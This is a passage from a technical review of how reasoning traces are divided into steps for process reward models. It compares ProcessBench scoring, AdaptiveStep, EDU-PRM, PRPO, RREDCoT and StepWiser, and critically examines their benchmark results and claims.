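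The evidence on how step boundaries affect annotator agreement is only suggestive. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about audio, lists ambiguous step parsing as one possible reason its two model annotators disagreed, and discards traces with severe parsing errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which labels the first error in 237 traces, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning. The final rule counts a false claim as an error even if the model is only trying out an idea, but does not count a correct attempt that the model later drops. People can evidently disagree about the first error even when the steps are already numbered.

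### Training on one kind of step and testing on another

ProcessBench stores each solution as a list of steps, so the tester can easily insert the marker that a PRM requires after each one.

Mismatched separators can still cause data loss if nobody notices them. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which studies model uncertainty rather than PRMs, told models to put each step on its own line but then split their answers at blank lines. Mistral's answers to 185 of 1,319 GSM8K problems (14.0%) had fewer than two steps after splitting, so the study had to exclude those problems. It excluded none for some other models.

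A difference in step size is harder to correct. A PRM trained on PRM800K has learned mostly from steps that are single sentences or equations, but ProcessBench requires one verdict per paragraph. The PRM will have seen few steps in which a false sentence is followed by several true ones before the marker. A PRM trained on paragraphs has the opposite problem when it scores single lines, some of which will look unfinished. A different group, Zheng and colleagues, argue in their survey of PRMs that awkward cuts lead PRMs to penalise valid partial steps, but they don't measure how often this happens.

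The threshold may not carry over either. He et al. didn't trust thresholds from datasets like ProcessBench, so they flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B got 29.2 under this rule. When they used a low percentile of all the scores as the threshold, the same PRM got 46.5 on the same sections, 17 points higher with no change to its training. They considered the higher figure an overestimate because the percentile rule flags a fixed share of sections, however high or low the PRM's scores are.

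The reward model in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scores every token, so testing it on ProcessBench requires converting token scores into step scores. One of the paper's methods judges a step by the change in score between the end of the previous step and the end of this one. The benchmark's step boundaries therefore determine which two token scores are used to judge each step.

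Unequal steps may not be the reason a PRM does badly on a new benchmark. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K and another on their own proofs, in which each step has a matching formal step that a computer can check. The PRM800K version scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, while the proof-trained version scored 74.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.3. On a benchmark made from the new proofs, the proof-trained version did better, scoring 74.7 to the PRM800K version's 60.3.

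Step size doesn't explain this well, because training on PRM800K's one-line steps still raised the ProcessBench score by almost nine points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute it to the similarity between the solutions in PRM800K and ProcessBench, and to a difference in labelling. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas their own labels can be stricter.

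The original ProcessBench results support the same conclusion. Both PRMs learned from one-line steps, but the *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 31.5 and the one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels, though the two PRMs also started from different base models.

### Scores in 2026

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported ProcessBench scores of 84.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, 84.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these models was trained specifically for the task. The small verifier trained on PRM800K scored 83.0. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reported scores of 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench for a 14-billion-parameter PRM that reads the steps before and after the one it is judging.

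OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in the original 2024 tests, higher than any of these, but with a different prompt. It had to give the index of the first faulty paragraph, while the 2026 prompt required a label on every step and an overall verdict. The lower scores therefore don't show that the newer models are worse at finding mistakes. The three Claude models are within half a point of each other, which may mean that many of the remaining misses are cases where the location of the first error is debatable.

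The four commercial models found the first error in only 47% to 49% of PRMBench cases. PRMBench has more steps, and shorter ones, than ProcessBench, but the gap in scores doesn't measure the effect of that difference. The PRMBench figure is plain accuracy rather than F1, and GPT-4o wrote most of the errors. Also, in about a quarter of the cases the "error" is a redundant or circular step, which a verifier looking for false statements could reasonably accept.

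## AdaptiveStep and EDU-PRM: starting a new step where the model is uncertain

Line breaks reflect how a model lays out its text. *AdaptiveStep* and EDU-PRM, a method from *Process Reward Modeling with Entropy-Driven Uncertainty* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), instead put boundaries where the policy was unsure which token to write next. The reasoning could have gone another way at such a point, so it seems like a good place to evaluate it. Measuring this uncertainty also takes little extra compute, because the policy already calculates a probability for every possible token.

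### How AdaptiveStep divides a solution

Liu and colleagues prepared their training data as follows:

1. MetaMath-Mistral, a maths model, wrote 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, and the researchers removed duplicates.
2. They recorded the model's confidence in every token.
3. They pooled these values and set a threshold so that 2% of tokens fell below it.
4. Each token below the threshold became a boundary.
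5. The same model completed the solution eight times from each boundary. A step counted as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer.

This gave 388,000 labelled solutions. The average solution was 200 tokens long and had about four cuts. Each solution also had a label at its end. Liu and colleagues used the data to train two PRMs, one based on Mistral and one on Llama.

AdaptiveStep takes the 2% from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which it cites for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. Even if that is true of people, it has no obvious bearing on how often a language model makes an important choice. The paper doesn't test other percentages.

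The paper is also ambiguous about which step the uncertain token belongs to. One sentence says it may start a new step, and another says it is the last token of the old one. Suppose the policy was unsure about the 25 in "36 − 9 = 25", the mistake in the pens solution. If 25 starts a new step, the rollouts for the old step begin after the equals sign and some of them will write 27, so that step's label doesn't reflect the mistake. If 25 ends the old step, the rollouts begin after 25 and test that choice directly. The second reading fits better with how Liu and colleagues use the finished PRM to guide generation, where it scores text that ends in the uncertain token.

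Confidence also depends on which token the policy writes. A worked example in Liu and colleagues' conference slides uses a threshold of 55.7%. At that threshold, if the policy gives 27 a probability of 60% and 25 a probability of 40%, writing 25 leads to a cut but writing 27 does not.

In the slides' example, the problem is to find how much more Janet spends on piano lessons than on clarinet lessons in a year. The solution adds the two weekly costs when it should subtract them, giving 13,520 dollars instead of 1,040. The slides mark low confidence at a 5 in an earlier multiplication, at the word "music" and at the final answer, but not at the plus sign, where the calculation goes wrong. A model can be confident when it makes a mistake, so the nearest step boundary may come some way after the error.

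### Where the cuts fall

Liu and colleagues counted how often their method cut at each kind of token in solutions from MetaMath-Mistral and a related model, MetaMath-Llama. The table shows five of these kinds.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens, Mistral | Share of cuts, Mistral | Share of tokens, Llama | Share of cuts, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 3.85% | 2.70% | 2.47% | 6.69% |
| Mathematical expression | 3.85% | 21.03% | 3.70% | 20.24% |
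| Conjunction | 20.51% | 29.00% | 20.99% | 23.48% |
| Noun | 15.38% | 11.01% | 14.82% | 7.35% |
| Punctuation | 26.92% | 4.61% | 28.40% | 14.91% |

With either model, mathematical expressions contain more than five times their proportional share of the cuts. This is encouraging because a PRM should catch wrong numbers in expressions.

The figures for line breaks are less consistent. Liu and colleagues emphasise that only 2.7% of cuts fall at line breaks, but with MetaMath-Llama, line breaks receive almost three times their proportionate share of the cuts. Some models seem to be more confident at line breaks than others.

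For code, AdaptiveStep used a different policy and counted a program as correct if it passed all its tests. The programs averaged 5.69 steps and 14.4 lines. About 80% of the cuts were in comments, mostly ones that plan the lines to come. AdaptiveStep says comments make up only 19% of the tokens, and concludes that planning is harder for the model than writing code. But its table puts comments at 73.85% of tokens and 19.98% of lines, so the 19% is apparently a share of lines. Comments' share of the cuts is therefore only slightly larger than their share of the tokens.

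The pattern is easier to interpret in code. Boolean operators such as "and" make up 0.26% of the tokens but 3.21% of the cuts, and getting one wrong can change what the whole program does.

### Choosing solutions and choosing tokens

Liu and colleagues compared their PRMs with *Math-Shepherd*'s and with ER-PRM, another PRM trained on rollouts. In best-of-N, each PRM scored a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The Llama-based *AdaptiveStep* PRM did best in three of four settings; the exception was MATH with solutions from MetaMath-Llama. The Mistral-based one did poorly on MATH. The other two PRMs had been trained on problems from the MATH test set, though not on the 500 in this comparison, so *AdaptiveStep* was at some disadvantage on MATH.

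The second test, guided decoding, is more demanding for a PRM. The policy generates text normally until its most likely next token has a probability below the threshold. The PRM then scores several of the most likely tokens and picks one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with each PRM's base model in brackets.

| Test and policy | No PRM | *Math-Shepherd* (Mistral) | *AdaptiveStep* (Mistral) | ER-PRM (Llama) | *AdaptiveStep* (Llama) |
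|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, MetaMath-Mistral | 77.10 | 75.66 | 77.33 | 75.13 | 79.53 |
| GSM8K, MetaMath-Llama | 81.80 | 81.73 | 82.56 | 81.58 | 83.47 |
| MATH, MetaMath-Mistral | 25.00 | 27.60 | 26.80 | 27.80 | 28.60 |
| MATH, MetaMath-Llama | 38.80 | 41.00 | 41.20 | 38.60 | 42.00 |

The *AdaptiveStep* PRM does better in seven of eight comparisons with PRMs that have the same base model. This is the paper's best evidence for its way of dividing steps. The PRM has to choose between individual tokens in the middle of a sentence, and the *AdaptiveStep* PRM was trained at such positions, while the other PRMs were trained at the ends of lines. Training at any mid-sentence positions might have helped as much.

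The scores rose from 77.10 to 79.53 and from 25.0 to 28.6. The paper's introduction gives these gains as 3.15% and 14.4%, which are relative improvements and sound larger than the absolute gains of 2.43 and 3.6 points. For code, guided decoding raised the score on 175 LeetCode problems from 26.28% to 28.00%, which is three more problems.

### Moving the scoring positions

In the paper's most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the PRMs the same and changed only where they gave scores. Each PRM scored at five random positions in the solution instead of at low-confidence tokens or line breaks. The figures are for best-of-64 and correspond to whole numbers of problems out of the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set.

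| PRM | Usual positions | Score there | Score at random positions | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaptiveStep* (Llama) | Low confidence | 90.45 | 90.22 | −3 |
| *AdaptiveStep* (Mistral) | Low confidence | 85.82 | 86.96 | +15 |
| *Math-Shepherd* (Mistral) | Line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 | −4 |
| ER-PRM (Llama) | Line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 | −13 |

When scores were taken at other points instead of at uncertain tokens, one *AdaptiveStep* PRM got three fewer problems right and the other got fifteen more. Scoring where the policy was unsure therefore can't have contributed much to the best-of-N results.

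Liu and colleagues see the result as a strength of their PRM, which they say handles new positions because it was trained on many kinds. That may be part of the reason, but *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM was trained on only one kind and lost just four problems.

The cuts might still have helped during training, which this test doesn't measure. Measuring that would require training a second PRM on the same solutions with the same number of cuts in random places, which Liu and colleagues didn't do. Their other comparisons suggest that different factors matter more. Changing the base model from Mistral to Llama, with the same training data, gained 61 problems. On the Mistral base, *AdaptiveStep* scored slightly below *Math-Shepherd* when each used its usual positions. MetaMath-Mistral also generated both the training solutions and the candidates in this test, so the *AdaptiveStep* PRMs were scoring the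 kind of solutions they were trained on.

Best-of-N may be insensitive to where the scores are placed. Once a mistake has ruined a solution, a PRM trained on rollouts should give every later position a low score, so taking the lowest score will catch the mistake whichever of those positions are scored. Zhang and colleagues found that the lowest score in existing PRMs often falls on the final-answer step, which means these PRMs are partly scoring outcomes. If best-of-N is insensitive to placement, it is a poor way to compare step boundaries, and guided decoding is a better one.

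### The cost claim

Liu and colleagues say that their training data costs over 30% less to produce than the data for existing open PRMs. For maths, they attribute the saving to using one model and eight rollouts per step, whereas ER-PRM used sixteen rollouts and *Math-Shepherd* used several models. Halving the rollouts saves money however the solution is divided. They also used fewer solutions, 388,000 against about 440,000 for *Math-Shepherd*. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of cutting at uncertain tokens.

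The figures for code are easier to interpret. With eight rollouts per step or line, 5.69 steps need about 46 rollouts per program, while 14.4 lines would need 115. But this reduction comes from having fewer steps, so a rule that cut after every two or three lines would reduce the number of rollouts about as much.

### EDU-PRM: branching at uncertain tokens

Cao and colleagues use entropy instead of confidence, so a boundary doesn't depend on which token the policy writes next. They use the standard entropy formula but add $10^{-10}$ to each probability before taking its logarithm, so the logarithm is defined when a probability is zero. A position becomes a boundary if its entropy is above 1.0.

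With a threshold of 1.0, a new step can start only where at least three tokens are plausible. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-two logarithms, so it never exceeds the threshold. So the 60/40 choice between 27 and 25 would not produce a boundary, even though it decides whether the answer is right.

Cao and colleagues also exclude a list of mathematical symbols as boundaries, because branching there often garbled the text. *AdaptiveStep* places a fifth of its cuts inside mathematical expressions, so the two methods can locate the important choices in different places.

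At each boundary the solution splits into two branches, one starting with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely. Both then always take the most likely token until the next boundary. This produces a tree of solutions, and each complete path through it ends in an answer that a model can compare with the known one. The label for a piece of text is the share of paths through it that end in a correct answer.

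Suppose that after "36 − 9 =" the policy assigns probabilities of 60% to 27, 20% to 25, and 10% each to 24 and 26. The entropy is 1.09 with natural logarithms, so the solution splits. The branch with 27 reaches £23 and the branch with 25 reaches £25. If nothing else is uncertain, these branches get labels of 1 and 0 respectively, and the text before the split gets 0.5. The two solutions are identical up to the split, so the difference between their labels must come from the token chosen there. This is more precise than labelling a whole line. The 0.5 isn't the policy's real success rate, though, because it counts both branches equally and the policy would write 27 in 60% of cases.

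### What "1.5% of the data" means

Cao and colleagues say their PRM comes close to Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM with only 1.5% of the data. That percentage compares the number of problems: they used 7,500 from MATH, while Zhang and colleagues used about 500,000 for Qwen's PRM.

From those 7,500 problems, Cao and colleagues made far more training examples. They generated up to 120 solutions to each, giving 723,000 complete solutions marked right or wrong, and added 682,000 partial solutions with labels from the tree. That makes about 1.4 million training instances. Zhang and colleagues wrote six to eight solutions per problem and filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. By that count, the two datasets are nearly the same size. (The units aren't quite the same, since one of Qwen's samples is a whole solution with a label on each step.)

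Needing fewer problems is still useful, because hard problems with reliable answers can be scarce. The tree may also save computation, since its branches share text and serve as one another's rollouts. But Cao and colleagues don't report how much computation they used to produce their data, so their 98% reduction in "query cost" applies only to the number of problems.

### What EDU-PRM's results show

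In one best-of-8 test on MATH, the 72-billion-parameter EDU-PRM reached 71.1% and Qwen's PRM reached 71.6%. A larger comparison of PRMs used another model to check the answers. For this comparison, Cao and colleagues trained their own version of *Math-Shepherd* and a variant of EDU-PRM that sampled tokens at random between boundaries instead of always taking the most likely one. The table shows accuracy when each PRM chose from 64 solutions.

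| Reward model | MATH, 72B | OlympiadBench, 72B | MATH, 7B | OlympiadBench, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-PRM | 64.7 | 30.2 | 50.6 | 19.4 |
| EDU-PRM with random sampling | 60.3 | 24.1 | 50.1 | 19.1 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, retrained | 60.4 | 24.7 | 46.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen's PRM | 61.7 | 28.6 | 62.5 | 25.8 |

The large EDU-PRM beat Qwen's PRM on both tests, but the small one was well behind. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored 67.9 on MATH, higher than any PRM in the table.

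The variant with random sampling places boundaries by the same entropy rule, yet at 72 billion parameters it did no better than *Math-Shepherd*. EDU-PRM's advantage at that size therefore seems to come from how the solutions continue between boundaries. Cao and colleagues explain it by saying that always taking the most likely token makes the data less noisy. At 7 billion parameters, the variant did beat *Math-Shepherd* by four or five points, so entropy boundaries may help a smaller model.

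Cao and colleagues also used ProcessBench, but only to test whether a PRM could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, not whether it could locate the first error. On the MATH solutions, the large EDU-PRM was right 88.4% of the time and Qwen's PRM 87.8%. The small EDU-PRM was right 56.2% of the time, where guessing would score about 50% because half the solutions were correct. These accuracies are for whole solutions, so they can't be compared with the F1 scores that ProcessBench normally reports. They also don't show whether ending steps at uncertain tokens makes mistakes easier to find.

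Branching generated better candidates than sampling separate solutions. With up to 64 branches, it solved 67.3% of MATH problems using about 23,500 tokens per problem, while sampling 64 separate solutions solved 64.7% using about 34,600. The same PRM chose the answer in both cases, so the gain came from the candidates. However, many of the branches begin near the start of a solution. If the branch limit is reached there, the rest of the solution is one long step.

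### PRPO: a fixed number of cuts

Both methods use a fixed threshold, so a solution full of uncertain tokens gets many steps and a confident one may get none. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a maximum number of cuts. It selects the five tokens with the highest entropy, then removes some, without replacing them, if needed to keep cuts at least ten tokens apart. If all five are in one short phrase, only one cut may remain. The pens solution, with 21 tokens, could have at most two.

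*EntroCoT* (2026) deals with this clustering more directly by dividing the solution into early, middle and late parts of equal length and choosing high-entropy positions across all three.

PRPO uses its segments to train a policy. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scores each segment, and every token in the segment receives

$$A_t = \frac{r_k - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar{R})$$

where $r_k$ is the segment's score, $R$ is the reward for the whole solution and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward among solutions to the same problem. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A segment scoring 0.9 adds about 1.4 to each of its tokens, and one scoring 0.2 subtracts about 1.0.

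Ding and colleagues also trained with other cuts, and the differences were enormous. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, four worked examples in the prompt | 49.8% |
| GRPO, no process reward | 61.2% |
| PRPO, random cuts | 2.4% |
| PRPO, equal segments | 29.8% |
| PRPO, cuts at high entropy | 64.4% |

This experiment tests something different from the *AdaptiveStep* one, which appeared to give the opposite result. Liu and colleagues moved the points where an already trained PRM scored completed solutions. In PRPO, the cuts determine which tokens are rewarded or penalised during training, so a bad cut can change the policy itself.

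Ding and colleagues suggest that random and equal segments mix correct reasoning with incorrect reasoning, so every reward is partly misplaced. But high-entropy cuts also leave long segments, at most six in a 1,000-token solution, and these must often be mixed too. GRPO gives a single reward to the whole solution, which allows the most mixing, yet it reached 61.2%.

A drop to 2.4% means the model collapsed, which could happen in this setup for reasons other than where the cuts fell. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues kept the entropy cuts and changed only how they rescaled the PRM's scores. Accuracy reached 64.0% and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch of training. The PRM may also have scored the random fragments poorly, because it was trained on whole paragraphs and random cuts can end in the middle of an expression. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of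 the drop was due to the position of the cuts.

The gain from good cuts is also modest. A simpler method, which averages the PRM's scores and adds the result to the reward for the whole solution, reached 64.0%, two problems out of 500 behind PRPO.

### Uncertainty about wording

A policy can be uncertain about a word that doesn't affect the answer. At the start of the third line of the pens solution, it might give "So", "Thus", "Hence" and "Then" a probability of 25% each. The entropy is 1.39 with natural logarithms, well above EDU-PRM's threshold, but all four words lead to the same subtraction. The 60/40 choice between 27 and 25 decides the answer but has an entropy of only 0.67, so EDU-PRM would start a new step at the connecting word and not at that choice.

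Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, call this the "trap of synonyms". The distinction is between uncertainty about the next token, $Y$, and how much that token affects the final answer, $A$. Given the text so far,

$$I(Y; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid Y) \le H(Y)$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information, which is how much learning the next token reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. It can't exceed the token's own entropy, so a nearly certain token reduces that uncertainty only slightly on average. But it can be much smaller than the entropy, and is zero for the four synonyms, so a high-entropy token may or may not be an important choice.

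How often this happens depends partly on definition. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which Ding and colleagues cite to support their cuts, found that high-entropy tokens are often words such as "however", "because" and "thus", and describes them as forks in the reasoning. Raising the sampling temperature at those tokens also worked much better than raising it elsewhere, so at least some of them matter. Cao and colleagues found similar words at their branch points, including "then", "if", "thus" and "so". Replacing "so" with "if" may well change the argument, but replacing it with "thus" rarely will.

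*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the tokens that help plan a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan one. Many of the others are variations in phrasing or calculation. This supports the objection, though the figure probably overstates it for PRMs, because a PRM should examine uncertain calculations such as 36 − 9 even though they have nothing to do with planning.

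One response is to filter high-entropy tokens by vocabulary. *ARES* (2025), which uses these tokens to shape rewards, counts only those on a list of words that a GPT model judged relevant to reasoning. This excludes ordinary nouns, such as "music" in Janet's solution. But the list includes both "therefore" and "thus", so uncertainty about which of these synonyms to use can still count.

### RREDCoT's hybrid

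Ielanskyi and colleagues first split the reasoning at line breaks or other simple markers, then use entropy to decide which boundaries to keep. They add up the token entropies in each segment, merge the neighbouring pair with the lowest combined total, and repeat until they reach the number of segments they want.

Suppose the four lines of the pens solution have total entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. The neighbouring pairs add up to 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0, so lines 1 and 2 merge first. If the target is three segments, merging stops there, and line 3, which contains the mistake, remains a separate step. If the target is two, lines 3 and 4 merge next.

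In this scheme, a choice between synonyms can't create a boundary, and no boundary can fall inside an equation that fits on one line. But uncertainty about wording still adds to a segment's total, so a wordy line with several synonyms could stay separate while two short lines of important arithmetic merge. Like any rule that starts from line breaks, the method also depends on how the policy lays out its text.

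To assign credit, *RREDCoT* measures how much each segment raises the model's probability of writing a reference answer and solution. This avoids rollouts, which take a great deal of compute for long reasoning. In one analysis with up to 40 segments per solution, estimating the segments' values by sampling took about 80 GPU-hours, while *RREDCoT* took 0.3.

Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with their method and reported higher scores than with GRPO on four of five maths tests, including 90.8% against 85.0% on the 2024 AIME. Their method took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO, and the two runs used different learning rates, each chosen to suit its method. They didn't train with plain line breaks or with entropy cuts alone, so the gain could come entirely from the way they assign credit.

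## StepWiser: training a model to mark its own steps

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a large language model divide solutions by the purpose of each passage, then trained smaller policies to mark the same kind of division as they write. Cutting at line breaks or uncertain tokens doesn't take purpose into account. The paper calls each step a "chunk", and the policy puts a tag at each end of it.

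### Three rules for a chunk

The large model worked from three rules:

1. A chunk has one purpose, such as setting up an equation, finishing a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
2. The logic inside it is unbroken, and a new chunk begins when the focus shifts.
3. A new chunk also begins at a clear transition, for example when the solution moves from finding a value to checking it.

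These rules are meant to prevent fragments like those in a solution by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The model wrote "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", then a blank line, then the equation. Splitting at double newlines makes the introduction one step, the equation another, and the rest of the simplification at least three more. Under the three rules, all of this is one chunk, whose purpose is to simplify the second term.

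A drawback of the bigger step is that a single verdict can cover two mistakes without distinguishing between them. In this chunk, the model loses a −i while rewriting z − i + 2, and later adds the top and bottom of a fraction instead of dividing them. Cutting at double newlines would put these mistakes in different steps.

The rules also don't specify how large a chunk should be. In the pens solution, lines 2 and 3 both help to find the discounted price, so they would probably share a chunk, as they share a step under the equation cut. But "find the price of twelve discounted pens" is also a single purpose, and a chunk with that purpose would include line 1.

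### How the policy learns to write the tags

Xiong and colleagues made the training data for the small model as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection of maths problems.
2. The researchers threw out the wrong solutions and kept up to four correct ones per problem.
3. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from Meta, divided each solution into chunks eight times.
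4. The researchers kept only the versions that reproduced the original text exactly and used the tags properly.
5. They fine-tuned the small model on those versions.

They did much the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. The check in stage 4 catches any version in which Llama reworded or corrected the solution, but it doesn't check the boundaries, so two versions that divide the same solution in different places could both pass. All the training solutions reached the right answer, while a PRM is most useful on solutions that don't. The policy has to generalize from its training solutions to divide a muddled argument.

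Fine-tuning reduced the number of steps by about a third and left accuracy almost unchanged:

| Policy | Steps, double newlines | Steps, own chunks | Tokens per solution | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.6 | 6.0 | 687, then 714 | 44.2%, then 44.7% |
| 7B | 9.9 | 6.8 | 733, then 768 | 73.3%, then 73.3% |

Solutions became 4% to 5% longer, perhaps mostly because of the tags themselves.

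### Labelling the chunks

To label a chunk, Xiong and colleagues ran 16 rollouts from the end of it. One of their labelling rules is the lax one from *Math-Shepherd*, which counts a step as correct if any rollout succeeds. Another compares the success rate after the chunk, $q_k$, with the rate before it:

$$\frac{q_k}{q_{k-1}} > \gamma$$

StepWiser sets $\gamma$ to 0.8 for the small model and 0.7 for the large one. Suppose 90% of rollouts succeed after line 2 of the pens solution and 25% after line 3. The ratio is 0.28, below both values, so line 3 fails the second rule, although it would pass the lax one.

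The ratio rule is still fairly lenient. StepWiser criticises the lax rule for treating a fall from 60% to 55% the same as a rise from 10% to 50%, but the ratio rule would also pass both, since the fall gives a ratio of 0.92.

With a ratio, the label depends on where a step begins as well as where it ends. A fragment such as "we have:" should hardly change the success rate, so its ratio will be close to 1 and it will count as correct. Cutting at double newlines therefore produces many positive labels on steps that contain no reasoning.

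Having fewer steps also meant that labelling took less computation. For the small model, the number of labelled steps fell from 5.46 million to 3.46 million. At 16 rollouts per step, that reduced the total from about 87 million rollouts to about 55 million. Labelling the 7B model's chunks still took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors. If labelling time is proportional to the number of steps, labelling steps split at double newlines would have taken about 20 days.

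### What the chunks did for the judge

StepWiser's PRM is a "judge" that writes an analysis of the chunk before giving its verdict. Xiong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, rewarding it when the verdict matched the label. For comparison, they also trained ordinary PRMs on the labels with supervised learning. These answer with a plus or minus sign without writing an analysis first.

To test the chunks, StepWiser trains 1.5B models of both kinds on either steps cut at double newlines or the policy's own chunks. The scores are average F1 on ProcessBench, whose solutions are already divided into paragraphs, so only the training steps differ.

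| Training | Label | Double newlines | Own chunks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Any success | 27.5 | 27.2 | −0.3 |
| Supervised | Ratio | 23.9 | 24.1 | +0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Any success | 32.4 | 36.1 | +3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ratio | 31.0 | 36.2 | +5.2 |

Chunks did not change the average score under supervised training, but they raised it under reinforcement learning. The gains appear on all four parts of ProcessBench with both labels and are largest on the two hardest. This consistency is reassuring because individual scores can move a lot. For example, under supervised training with the lax label, chunks raised the GSM8K score by 5.6 points and lowered the MATH score by 5.0.

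Xiong and colleagues suggest that chunking removes noisy, uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to data quality than supervised training. This is plausible, since a judge can learn little from a step like "we have:". But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the judges trained that way also wrote an analysis and the supervised ones didn't. An empty fragment gives a judge nothing to analyse, so fuller steps might help by improving the analysis. The researchers also trained a judge by reinforcement learning without the analysis, and it scored 34.3, but they only did this on chunks. A matching run on steps split at double newlines would help to separate the two explanations.

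The amount of data each judge was trained on may matter too. The paper describes 800 rounds of reinforcement learning with 1,024 examples each, or about 820,000 in total. If the small judges trained for that long, they used only a fraction of the labelled steps, and more of those steps would have been fragments when the text was split at double newlines. Supervised training on the whole dataset wouldn't have this problem.

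ProcessBench might favour a judge trained on chunks, because its test steps are similar. A language model divided the benchmark's solutions into paragraphs that were meant to be logically complete. This can't be the main explanation, though, because it should have helped the supervised PRMs as well.

It is also unclear whether chunks help a judge find mistakes or only make it raise fewer false alarms. The paper breaks down the results for the double-newline judge that scored 32.4, but two of its tables list different training labels for that judge. If the label was the ratio, the judges found about 32% of first errors with either kind of step, averaged over the four parts, while chunks raised the share of correct solutions they accepted from 36% to 44%, so the whole gain would come from fewer false alarms. If it was the lax label, chunks raised the share of first errors found from 32% to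 36% and the share of correct solutions accepted from 36% to 38%.

The comparison covers only the 1.5B model, and the results may not hold for larger ones. The written analysis raised the 1.5B judge's score by 1.9 points and the 7B judge's by 12.6, so the effect of chunks could also be very different at 7B. The best 7B judge scored 61.9 in a single pass, but without a double-newline version to compare it with, it is unclear how much of that is due to the chunks. The comparison also lacked a control with equally long steps cut in arbitrary places, so the benefit at 1.5B might come from longer steps in general.

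### Using the tags while the policy writes

Since the policy closes each chunk with a tag, a judge can check the chunk before the policy goes on, which a method that divides only finished solutions can't do. Xiong and colleagues discarded the chunks the judge rejected and had the policy try again, up to five times. With the judge trained on ratio labels, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.7% to 51.9% for the small policy and from 73.3% to 79.0% for the large one. The gain required generating extra text, and the small policy discarded more than it kept, about 885 tokens per solution against 596.

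### Asking for tags in the prompt

*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* takes the simpler approach of skipping the fine-tuning and telling the policy in its prompt to put numbered tags around each "episode" of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards each episode separately. Part of the reward is for stability, measured by how little the model's likely answers change when small random noise is added to its internal state at the end of the episode. A correct final answer adds 1 to the total reward however many episodes there are, but every episode adds its own stability reward, so a policy could increase its total by writing more tags.

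Belkhiter and colleagues object that prompted tags make the output longer and that models make mistakes with them because pretraining doesn't cover the task. The extra length appears minor in StepWiser's figures, and its fine-tuning directly addresses the second objection. Ding and colleagues similarly object that labels such as "Step" generalise poorly to models that haven't learned to write them at every stage.

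Models also interpret the same formatting instruction differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, the mismatched separators led to the loss of 14.0% of Mistral's answers but only 0.2% of Qwen's, because Mistral followed the instruction literally while Qwen added unrequested blank lines.

Reasoning models may be harder still to instruct. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) treats prompting the model to end each step with a conclusion as the ideal, but cites evidence that writing out long reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. It therefore cuts finished traces at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", tags each piece, has a larger model summarise it, and then trains a model on the tagged traces. As in StepWiser, the policy learns the format from examples it did not divide itself, though here the cuts are based on a list of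 words.

### Asking yes or no at each possible boundary

A model can also place boundaries in finished text without rewriting it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to do this for *Language Matters*, a study of how reasoning differs between languages. They collected about 3,300 solutions from several models and had GPT-4o insert separators between steps, for about $35 in total. They then fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to decide at each newline whether a new step begins. One training run took about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

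The classifier's decisions matched GPT-4o's with an F1 of about 96. This is the usual F1, which accounts for both missed and false boundaries, and it differs from ProcessBench's score. The figure may be slightly too high, because Tam and colleagues used the same held-out solutions to choose their training settings. It also measures only how well the classifier imitates GPT-4o, so it is little evidence of whether the steps work well for a PRM.

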